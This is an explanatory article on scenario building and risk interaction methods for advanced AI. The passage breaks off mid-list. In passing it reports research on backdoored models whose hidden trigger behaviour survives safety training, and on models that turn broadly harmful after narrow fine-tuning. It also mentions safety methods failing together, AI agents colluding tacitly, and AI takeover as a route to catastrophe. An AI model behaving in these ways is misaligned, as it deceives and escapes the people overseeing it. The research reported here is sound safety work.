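# Scenario construction and risk interaction analysis for advanced AI

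## What scenarios and risk interaction analysis are

Scenario construction means describing ways the future could go in enough detail that people can compare and plan for them. Risk interaction analysis is the study of how hazards cause, strengthen or block one another over time. The two overlap a good deal. A scenario in which several things go wrong together has to include a reason why they would, and a study of how risks interact usually produces scenarios. Military strategists, oil companies and nuclear engineers developed the older methods, mostly for events too rare or too new to have a record. Researchers and governments now apply them to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

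### Basic terms

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a dangerous capability in an AI model or a weakened safeguard. A risk is the possible harm, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines both words in nearly the same way. However, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management in organisations, counts good surprises as well as bad ones as risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower sense for AI because ISO 31000 deals with an organisation's own objectives, while the risks of AI extend to society at large.

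Keeping likelihood and severity separate, instead of multiplying them straight away, helps distinguish risks with the same average loss. Suppose one risk has a one-in-100 chance each year of losing £10 million, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing £1 billion. Both average £100,000 a year, but a government would prepare for them quite differently. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed defining a risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues build on that definition.

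Analysts have some choice over which part of a causal chain to call the hazard. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a model's capabilities as hazards because the same capability can serve good and bad ends, but acknowledges that separating hazards from other sources of risk is somewhat subjective.

A factor is a feature of the world that affects the outcome and can take several values, called states. For example, competition between AI developers is a factor, and "intense" is one of its states. Other writers call factors "descriptors" or "critical uncertainties". An interaction occurs when one risk changes the likelihood of another or the damage it would do. If thieves steal a model from a developer with poor security, the developer suffers a loss, and misuse of the model by others becomes more likely.

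### A four-factor example

An invented example shows how these terms fit together. It has four factors with two states each.

| Factor | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | intense | moderate |
| Pre-release testing | cut short | thorough |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | common | rare |
| Government oversight | weak | strong |

Choosing one state for every factor gives a configuration, which describes the world at one time. The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states, here 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. This number grows fast as factors or states are added. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) works through a small case with five factors of three states each, which already has 243 configurations. Ten such factors would give 59,049.

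In the example, shortened testing is a hazard because it weakens a safeguard, and the damage from cyberattacks is the risk. Competition and oversight cause no harm by themselves, but they plausibly affect the rest. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals, which is a reason to expect intense competition and shortened testing to occur together. The bare list of 16 does not reflect this link, so a world with intense competition and thorough testing appears in it just like any other.

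### Three things called a scenario

"Scenario" is the most confusing of these terms. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) notes that it can mean a description of a future state or of how events develop. In work on AI, three meanings are worth distinguishing.

Sometimes a scenario is a configuration. For Weimer-Jehle, it is a row of numbers, one for each factor. An example is "intense competition, testing cut short, common attacks, weak oversight", which includes no dates or causes.

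Touzet and colleagues instead use "scenario" to mean a pathway, the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. In the example, one pathway might begin when a developer learns that a rival is about to release a model and skips the last two weeks of testing on its own. The testers therefore miss the model's ability to find unknown flaws in hospital software. A criminal group discovers that ability and uses it, and several hospitals lose their records and cancel operations. A pathway has an order and a causal claim at each step, but it covers only a small part of the world, and this one leaves out government oversight.

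A narrative is a fuller story, with a setting, actors and motives. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five of them, from a "Slow Burn" in which progress slows to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These scenarios began as combinations of critical uncertainties, so they were configurations before they were narratives. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news business, describes narratives as a common way of making scenarios accessible to a broad audience.

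How to check a scenario depends on which type it is. For a configuration, the natural check is whether all its states could hold at once. For a pathway, it is whether each step would follow from the one before, and how often. A narrative needs both checks, and its prose can make either one easy to forget.

### Four purposes

People also build scenarios for different reasons. Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. These correspond to predicting the future, exploring possible futures, and describing a wanted one. Stress-testing should be a separate category because it also requires a plan to test against a possible future.

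Predicting means estimating what will happen and preferably how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts expert surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power as forecasting methods. It treats scenario-based planning as a complement to them that may be most useful for reasoning about sharp breaks from a trend. According to Börjeson and colleagues, the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have gone further and kept the word "scenario" out of prediction entirely. Börjeson and colleagues chose to apply the word to predictions too because so many practitioners already did.

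Exploring means mapping what could happen without choosing among the possibilities. As a small example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Exploring suits deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes.

Analysts stress-test a plan by considering it in several different futures and looking for those where it fails. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for this use, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. The older typology has no single category for stress tests. FoAM's online guide *scenario methods* lists the finer types that Börjeson and colleagues proposed. A stress test could arguably fall under "what if", which they class as prediction,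 or "strategic", which they class as exploration.

For some scenarios, people first agree on an outcome they want or dread, then work out how to reach or avoid it. An OECD expert group on AI futures (2024) set out desirable and undesirable futures, then ran scenario exercises on how to steer between them. Van Notten et al. (2003) call scenarios that include such value judgements normative, as opposed to descriptive.

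A set of scenarios that serves one of these purposes can mislead readers who use it for another. The Government Office for Science assumed no policy intervention by the UK government in its five futures, so that officials could add a policy and see what changed. That assumption is sensible for a stress test but would be strange in a forecast, since governments do intervene. The office also did not assess how likely each scenario was, so readers have no basis for giving each of the five a 20% chance.

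Touzet and colleagues, however, argue that scenarios without probabilities cannot support real decisions about trade-offs, and that estimates without scenarios cannot give a full picture of the risk. Whether a scenario needs a probability seems to depend on its purpose. A ministry can discover that its plan fails in one future without knowing how likely that future is, but it will want at least a rough likelihood before it spends a large sum on fixing the plan.

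Choosing what to include in a scenario is also a judgement. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing researchers use these methods, quotes an earlier writer's view that scenarios "are always selective and political". The four-factor example leaves out chip supply, public opinion and war, and a different author might have included all three.

### From war planning to reactor safety

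Modern scenario work grew out of military planning after the Second World War. Kahn, a strategist at the US defence research institute RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might unfold so that officials would think through events with no precedent. In 1967 he and Wiener extended the approach to society at large in *The Year 2000*.

Pierre Wack brought scenario planning into business at Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s. Before the 1973 oil crisis, his team gave managers contrasting accounts of the oil market, including one with a sharp rise in prices. Wack described the work in a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, which *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, still cites. Consultants later made a grid the standard form of the Shell approach. They crossed two important uncertainties and wrote a story for each of the four combinations. The grid spread so widely that many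 practitioners took it for the whole field, but *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) found 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories.

A grid of two factors shows very little about interaction because it contains only one pair. The four factors in the invented example form six. In 1968, Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis, which can handle larger sets. Experts judge how the main factors in a system influence one another, the analyst collects their judgements in a table, and a calculation turns the table into scenarios of how the whole system would probably behave. The technique became popular, Weimer-Jehle writes, but critics objected, and some still do, that expert opinion is too weak a basis for complicated arithmetic.

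Nuclear engineers worked on chains of failures instead. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant. The analysts couldn't get that number by counting past catastrophes, so they broke the accident into smaller events, such as a component failure or an operator's mistake, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities along the possible sequences. They did this with diagrams called fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), this was the first large-scale use of those diagrams on a complex engineered system. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined the methods, and regulators came to rely on them.

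### Why AI assessors turned to these methods

AI developers mostly assess danger by testing capabilities, for example by giving a model hacking exercises or biology questions and recording how many it gets right. The score is useful, but whether harm follows also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want, whom they attack and how well the target can defend itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, whereas current practice often stops at the score. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, likewise conclude that a capability is a source of risk and that a better benchmark result does not translate directly into more harm.

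Benchmark scores can also miss important behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A better benchmark might have caught this fault, but no benchmark includes the hospitals, criminals and regulators whose actions determine how much damage a fault does.

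The other difficulty is that many of the most feared events have not happened, although some have. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had misused its model in a largely automated set of cyberattacks. But Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting hosted by Singapore, describes a major AI-enabled biological attack as something that may become possible within months or years, and such an event has no past frequency to look up. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

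Other fields have faced the same problem, and structured analysis of possible harms played a part in the disputes over smoking and over damage to the ozone layer. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists techniques that AI assessors could borrow: scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment of the kind used in the nuclear industry, structured ways of collecting expert judgement, systems thinking and causal mapping. According to both this edition and the 2026 edition, AI risk assessment does not yet use these techniques widely. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten such techniques for companies that aim to build AI with human-level abilities across most cognitive tasks. They expected risk managers in other industries to find the list obvious. They also warned that the techniques would not be enough by themselves, and that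 developers would still need to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

Interaction is another reason for assessors to look beyond tests of single capabilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tests leave out the interplay between attackers, targets and safeguards, and so can lead assessors to overestimate or underestimate risk. In the four-factor example, a test could show that a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Whether attacks then became common would still depend on how much testing the developer had time to do under pressure from rivals, and on whether a regulator had the power to hold the model back.

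## The ways in which risks interact

Two harms can happen together for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Suppose several hospitals and banks lose their computer systems in the same week. Cutting the links between their networks might be enough if the failure had spread from one network to the next, but it would achieve nothing if they had all bought the same faulty software. Much of the vocabulary for telling such cases apart comes from research on natural disasters and climate change.

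### Six kinds of interaction

A common cause is one condition that makes several harms more likely without any of them causing another. In the four-factor example, intense competition might push several developers to cut testing short. One of their models might then give dangerous medical advice and another might help criminals break into company networks, but neither harm causes the other. Something similar can happen inside a single model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who gave language models extra training on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in a wide range of other areas, so one change in training had made many harms more likely.

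In a cascade, one harm triggers the next. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how this can happen among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One agent's output often becomes another's input, so an early mistake can spread and grow. For instance, an agent that summarises a patient's records might leave out an allergy, and a second agent relying on that summary might then recommend a drug the patient is allergic to. The account is based on a review of earlier studies, and its map of how such risks connect still needs testing.

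Cascades are easy to claim after the fact, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that correlation alone does not demonstrate one. Ten hospitals' computer systems might fail on the same afternoon because a fault spread between them, which would be a cascade, or because all ten had installed the same faulty update.

Amplification means that one harm makes another worse without having started it. For example, if an AI-aided attack blacks out a city, fake emergency messages could lead to more injuries by sending people to shelters that do not exist. Gill and Malamud (2016) describe a similar interaction, called catalysis, in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*. A tropical storm can cause a flood by itself, but it does so more readily where people have cleared the vegetation or built over the ground.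 One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described groups of interacting AI agents as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

Safeguards can also fail together. AI developers often stack several so that one will catch what another misses, but this helps little if the same conditions defeat them all. Dung and Mai examined which of seven general conditions could defeat each of seven methods for making AI systems safe. The methods that are cheapest to use, such as training a model on human ratings or on another AI system's ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model that behaved well in training behaved dangerously in new situations. This comparison rests on reasoning about each method, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but they also cite a direct test.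 Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that three standard training methods could together fail to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a certain trigger.

Feedback occurs when a change has effects that strengthen or weaken that same change. In Gill and Malamud's example, a landslide blocks a river, and the water that builds up behind the blockage breaks it down and may set off further landslides. The most discussed loop in AI is that better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, a system that in 2025 improved some of the computing procedures used in AI development, so there is evidence for at least one link in this loop. They add that shortages of chips, energy or time for experiments can keep a reinforcing loop from growing without limit. Estimating where a loop settles usually takes a simulation.

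Some interactions reduce risk, so an assessment that counts only the harmful ones will overstate the danger. A tropical storm can stop a volcanic eruption from starting wildfires, an effect that Gill and Malamud call impedance. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger case from the European heatwave of 2018. Drought and heat cut crop yields by up to half in parts of central and northern Europe, but the same weather pattern brought extra rain to southern Europe, where good harvests helped prevent a jump in food prices. An AI counterpart might be a minor cyberattack that frightens hospitals into keeping paper records, so that the next attack does less damage.

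### A case that fits two descriptions

These categories can overlap. Suppose a criminal group steals a model from its developer and three months later uses it to break into a bank. If the group would never have attacked the bank without the model, this is a cascade. If it was planning the attack anyway and the model only helped it take more money, the theft amplified an existing risk. An investigator might find the same evidence in both cases, because the difference lies in what would have happened without the theft. The distinction still matters for prevention, since better security at the developer would have prevented the bank's loss in a cascade, while the bank would have needed better defences of its own if the theft only amplified the attack.

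Gill and Malamud faced the same difficulty with earthquakes and landslides. An earthquake can cause a landslide within minutes, and it can also loosen slopes so that landslides remain more likely for months or years. They call the immediate effect triggering and the lasting one increased probability, and treat the two as ends of a continuum. They suggest placing a case on it by asking how directly and how soon one event leads to the other. Their earlier study of 21 natural hazards found 90 interacting pairs. In 78 of them one hazard can trigger the other, and in 75 one can make the other more likely, so most pairs must involve both effects. A stolen AI model could similarly trigger one attack this year and make others more likely for several years, so it would help analysts to record both effects.

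### What interaction does to the arithmetic

Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years (10% of 10%). Suppose instead that the second has a 50% chance in years when the first occurs, while its overall chance stays at 10%. Both then happen in 5% of years. Each harm causes a loss of 10 when it happens alone. The table shows the average yearly loss for two different values of the combined loss when both happen.

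| | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither harm | 81% | 85% |
| Exactly one | 18% | 10% |
| Both | 1% | 5% |
| Average loss if both together cost 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loss if both together cost 100 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

When the costs simply add up, dependence leaves the average unchanged. Years with both harms become more common, but years with any harm at all fall from 19% to 15%. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule, which is that the expected total of several losses equals the sum of their expected values, whether or not they are independent:

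E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

The average loss rises only when the harms together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone. This is common. If one hospital closes, ambulances can drive to another, but if every hospital in the region closes, they have nowhere to go. In the example, this compounding raises the average loss from 2.0 to 2.8 even when the harms are independent, and dependence raises it further, to 6.0.

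The rule holds only if the 10% for the second harm already includes the times when the first harm causes it. If 10% is instead the second harm's chance in years without the first, and the first raises that chance to 50%, then its overall chance is 14%. The average loss rises to 2.4, even if the loss when both harms occur is just the sum of the two separate losses. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki warn against working out each loss in isolation and then adding the results.

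Safeguards are an extreme case of compounding, since the failure of one may do no harm, while the failure of all of them allows the harm to occur. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine add nothing. A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better choice. If the first safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails independently 30% of the time leaves a 3% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over methods that fail less often but fail at the same time as the others.

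Some scores for AI danger multiply factors such as a system's capability, its autonomy and its access to the outside world. Multiplying assumes that every factor is necessary, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Sienicki and Sienicki object that this assumption is often false. A chatbot that cannot act on its own can still help a person who intends harm.

### Catastrophe from accumulated harms

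The most ambitious claim about interaction is that many smaller harms from AI could combine to end civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or irreversible decline. One is a decisive catastrophe, which happens abruptly, as when an AI system far more capable than humans takes control. The other is an accumulative catastrophe, which builds up from harms that are not existential by themselves. The argument for the accumulative route has roughly five premises.

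1. Many different AI systems cause local harms, such as fraud, job losses and intrusive surveillance.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so these harms spread along particular routes.
3. Harms from different sources strengthen one another as they spread.
4. The build-up wears down society's ability to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.
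5. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

The evidence is weaker for premises further down this list. Harms of the first kind already occur. For the second premise, Kasirzadeh can point to older systems, such as electricity grids where one power station's failure spread, and financial markets where a small trading error set off a chain of automated responses. The third and fourth rest mainly on plausible mechanisms. For example, governments may increase surveillance, citizens may resist, and governments may respond with still more surveillance. The fifth has the least support. Kasirzadeh leaves measuring thresholds to other work and says researchers have yet to develop and validate models of the feedback involved.

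A thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040, shows how the premises might combine. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story makes the mechanism easy to follow, but a cyberattack of that size might be catastrophic even in a healthy society, so the example does not show how much of the damage came from the problems that had accumulated before it.

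Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic supports the second premise but offers little support for the fifth, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Connections can also soften a shock, as with the 2018 harvests. The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that attention to complexity helps people design better monitoring and find early warning signs. That is a good reason to collect data, but monitoring cannot show that society is close to a threshold until someone has worked out where the threshold is.

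*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 economic model from Stanford, tries to quantify the idea. It projects 19 indicators to 2075 under five disaster scenarios, including runaway AI and a leak of synthetic organisms. The modelled world recovers within 25 years of any single catastrophe, but shows no visible recovery in that time after several in quick succession. When the model includes what the paper calls a "modest interaction effect", three to five catastrophes together are enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction, judged by economic decline alone. But the size of that effect is an assumption, much like the choice of 100 rather than 20 for the joint loss in the table, so the result mainly shows how much depends on a number that nobody has measured.

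Other work on slow harm relies less on a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which concerns incremental AI development, quotes a 2002 warning by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that evolutionary development might erode humanity's potential or even its core values. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) examines harm that builds up through repeated, ordinary use of AI, although no single event clearly breaks a rule. It describes its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such harm always follows.

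### Compound failure and groups of AI agents

Sienicki and Sienicki are more guarded about how separate failures might combine. They consider seven areas where AI could contribute to very large harms, including infrastructure, military escalation, and biological and chemical misuse. A failure in one area can weaken the response in another. For example, a failed communications network slows the repair of a power grid, and economic losses leave less money for rebuilding. They argue that harm could reach civilisational scale directly, through a weakness that many systems share, or by spreading between systems. They do not claim that a build-up of interacting failures is more likely than a single large event, and they give no probabilities.

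They also insist that a catastrophe does not necessarily lead to permanent loss. They calculate the chance of an existential outcome by adding two parts. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to permanent loss. The second is the chance of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe, for example if people gradually and permanently lost their influence over important decisions. With invented figures, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance that it leads to permanent loss contribute 0.5%. If the gradual route has a 1% chance, the total is 1.5%, and an analyst who studied only sudden disasters would miss two-thirds of it.

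*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies harms that arise from groups of AI agents and that nobody could deduce by examining each agent separately. One of its two scenarios concerns a smart grid, an electricity network in which software agents trade and manage power. The agents may herd, all buying or selling at once and making prices swing. They may also collude tacitly, keeping prices high without agreeing to do so. Agents of different kinds can produce chaotic market movements, which suggests that using a greater variety of agents to prevent herding could cause other problems. In the other scenario, which concerns social welfare, interacting agents end up scoring citizens implicitly.

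Darius and colleagues built these scenarios from recent research on intelligent systems, not from observations of a working grid or welfare office. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to look for, but they cannot show how often such events would happen. Estimating that would be hard because, according to Jackson and colleagues, current frameworks for modelling AI risk cannot handle the number of variables involved or the changing interactions between them.

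### What hazard and climate research already had

Studies of natural disasters often assess each hazard separately and then overlay the resulting maps. Gill and Malamud argue that this can distort priorities and underestimate risk. In their framework, a full assessment compares all the hazards in a place, identifies how they interact, considers what happens when they coincide, and tracks how each event changes people's vulnerability to the next. They identified interactions in 90 of the 441 possible pairings of 21 natural hazards (21 × 21), and case studies exist for 74 of the 90.

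Nobody has made a comparable count for AI. Betley's and Hubinger's experiments produced observations, but only of individual models in a laboratory. The chain reactions observed in grids and markets involved older automated systems. Accumulative collapse, collusion in a smart grid and cascades in human-AI teams are still supported only by arguments from mechanisms that seem plausible to varying degrees.

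Climate researchers also lacked agreed terms for complex risk. Simpson and colleagues found that three special reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined only two such terms and used at least a dozen others. They proposed three levels of assessment. The simplest looks at one hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond. The next allows several causes to interact within each of those elements, and the most complex adds interactions between separate risks. For the 2018 heatwave, a simple assessment of transport might cover railway lines that buckled in the heat and restrictions on shipping, an alternative to rail, when rivers ran low. An assessment at the next level would include how strong winds, drought and heat combined to produce severe wildfires, which damaged infrastructure and killed more than 100 people in the Attica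 region of Greece. *Advances in complex climate change risk assessment for adaptation* (Simpson, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025) reviews later applications to cities, coasts and finance.

The 2021 framework's most useful idea for AI may be that responses to risk can themselves be a source of risk. During Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018, wealthy residents invested in private water supplies, which protected them but threatened the income the city needed to deal with the shortage. Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI systems that explain their recommendations. The explanations are meant to help people check the output, but long ones can overload a busy doctor, who may then accept the recommendation without checking it.

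Another advantage of natural hazards is their long record. Gill and Malamud report an argument by Marzocchi and colleagues that an estimate of tsunami risk over the next 50 years needs no separate calculation for earthquakes, because the historical record already includes the tsunamis that earthquakes caused. A forecast for the hours just after an earthquake does need that calculation. Advanced AI has no such record, so an assessor given a 10% chance of some harm has to ask whether that figure already includes the chance that other harms cause it.

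## Morphological analysis: listing and filtering combinations

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to work out which conditions could exist at the same time. The analyst lists every configuration of conditions and removes those that contradict themselves. This requires no probabilities or data on past harms. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) draws on some 80 published articles for examples of its use since then, in fields from engineering design to creative writing.

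### How the method works

The analyst chooses the factors, defines the states of each, checks every pair of states, discards any configuration that contains an impossible pair, and picks a few of the rest to develop. Checking the pairs, or cross-consistency assessment, is what makes the method practical. With N factors of v states each, the numbers are:

configurations = v^N

pairs of states to check = ½N(N − 1) × v²

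Nine factors with four states each have 262,144 configurations but only 576 pairs of states from different factors. Ruling out a single pair as impossible removes 16,384 configurations, so a group of experts can shorten a very large list in a few days without reading most of it. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, says the reduction is typically 90% or even 99%.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) is the fullest guide to the grounds for excluding a pair. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities was incompatible with giving everyone in the country shelters of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world. Prevention is a sensible strategy for some disasters, but nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Some exclusions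 are value judgements. Fire chiefs modelling accidents with hazardous materials ruled out giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it, because this would be bad policy, though possible.

Ritchey wants analysts to label value judgements so that readers don't mistake a preference for a fact. This matters for AI scenarios because if a future is missing from the set, a minister will probably assume that it cannot happen.

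Ritchey also advises analysts to write down the reason for each judgement immediately, since they will soon forget it and clients will ask. The first attempt at checking pairs usually goes badly because participants turn out to mean different things by the same word. Ritchey regards exposing these differences as one of the main benefits of the check, which he calls a "garbage detector". If two neighbouring states, such as "large" and "very large", get the same judgement against everything else, the group can merge them. If a state keeps getting the answer "it depends", the group should probably split it.

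### The four-factor example

The invented example of competition, testing, cyberattacks and oversight has six pairs of factors, each with four pairs of states, so an analyst has 24 judgements to make. Suppose she excludes only two pairs of states, because she decides that intense competition leaves no time for thorough testing and that strong oversight would never allow developers to cut testing short. Each exclusion removes 4 of the 16 configurations. No configuration contains both pairs, since testing cannot be thorough and cut short at once, so 8 remain.

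| Competition | Testing | Oversight | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| intense | cut short | weak | common or rare |
| moderate | cut short | weak | common or rare |
| moderate | thorough | weak | common or rare |
| moderate | thorough | strong | common or rare |

The two exclusions together also rule out intense competition with strong oversight, although nobody excluded that pair directly, because intense competition now requires shortened testing, and shortened testing requires weak oversight. Revealing such indirect effects is the most useful thing the method does, since people rarely notice them when they think up scenarios one at a time. However, neither exclusion involves cyberattacks, so attacks can still be common or rare in every row, and the exercise has not yet narrowed the possibilities for a hospital manager worried about them.

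The two exclusions already remove every configuration that pairs intense competition with strong oversight, and Ritchey warns against excluding that pair as well. Suppose the analyst later finds developers who test thoroughly despite intense competition, and lifts her first exclusion. The other exclusion alone leaves 12 configurations, two of which combine intense competition, thorough testing and strong oversight. The unnecessary exclusion would still delete those two. Ritchey therefore tells groups to ask whether the connection between each pair of factors is direct.

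In most applications, between 1% and 10% of configurations remain after filtering. Ritchey notes that scenarios of the distant future often keep far more, because it is hard to be confident that something could not happen by then.

### The UK government's two sets

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined the method with expert workshops to build its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team began with 27 narrow uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and global cooperation. It gave each factor two extreme outcomes for 2030, which it admitted was an "unrealistically binary simplification". This produced 32 combinations, and checking each outcome against every other reduced them to 13. The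 experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop.

Only after the vote did the writers put the detail back, scoring each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each factor.

| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
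| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

About 41% of the combinations survived the check, which fits Ritchey's remark about long-term futures. The vote removed more than half of the survivors, but it was on how interesting the scenarios were, so the rejected ones may be just as plausible as those kept. GO-Science also deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and this set, like the 2026 one, assumes no action from the UK government. No scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation, so an official could not use the set to think through a world of close cooperation, although its absence from the set is not evidence that such a world is unlikely.

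A smaller problem is that the consistency check compared only the extremes, while the "Wild West" scenario has a middling score of 3 for both capability and use. Judgements about the extremes may not apply to a world halfway between them.

The Government Office for Science reports that it used the same methodology, with some adjustments, for its June 2026 revision. It made labour displacement a sixth factor, separate from adoption, because AI could be widely used without replacing many workers. It moved constraints such as shortages of computing power into the capability factor, renamed several factors, and rewrote all the evidence behind them. It also defined the two ends of a five-point scale for each factor. Six factors with five points each allow 15,625 configurations, but the office reports a count of combinations, a shortlist and a vote only for the 2023 set. It also matches four of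 the five new scenarios to old ones. The new scenarios therefore look more like a thorough rewrite of the earlier ones than the result of filtering combinations again.

Some scores changed a lot in the rewrite. The successor to "Wild West" has a capability score of 1 instead of 3. "Knife's Edge" became "Take-Off", and its safety score fell from 4 to 1, partly because the scenario absorbed themes from "Unpredictable Advanced AI". The only entirely new scenario, "Augmented Growth", has strong cooperation between allies and fills the most obvious gap in the first set.

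The merger left another gap. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was the only 2023 scenario that combined very high capability with low use, and no 2026 scenario does so. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but adds that capability could rise without wider adoption if developers restricted access or if legal and cultural barriers persisted. Someone testing a policy for public services might well want to restore this combination, since a hospital trust could easily have access to excellent AI but no legal way to use it.

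### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used the same method for scenarios it published in July 2025. It started with 25 candidate factors and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, so that each would add something new. It dropped public backlash as too far "upstream", because a backlash would matter mainly through its effects on other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement. It dropped job losses as too far "downstream", because they depend largely on what AI systems can do by themselves. GO-Science, by contrast, gave job losses their own factor. Independent factors give a tidier list, but officials who work on employment will probably find GO-Science's set easier to use.

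All nine factors are yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone can download a very powerful model. A third is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced systems.

The Centre for Future Generations then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

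- An escalating race between the US and Chinese governments without AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The Centre thought AI would probably not become such a high security priority without those gains.
- Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse. It left these out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy.
- No great speed-up in research and no reliable way to make very capable AI share its developer's goals. It thought the missing method would matter less if AI stayed less capable.
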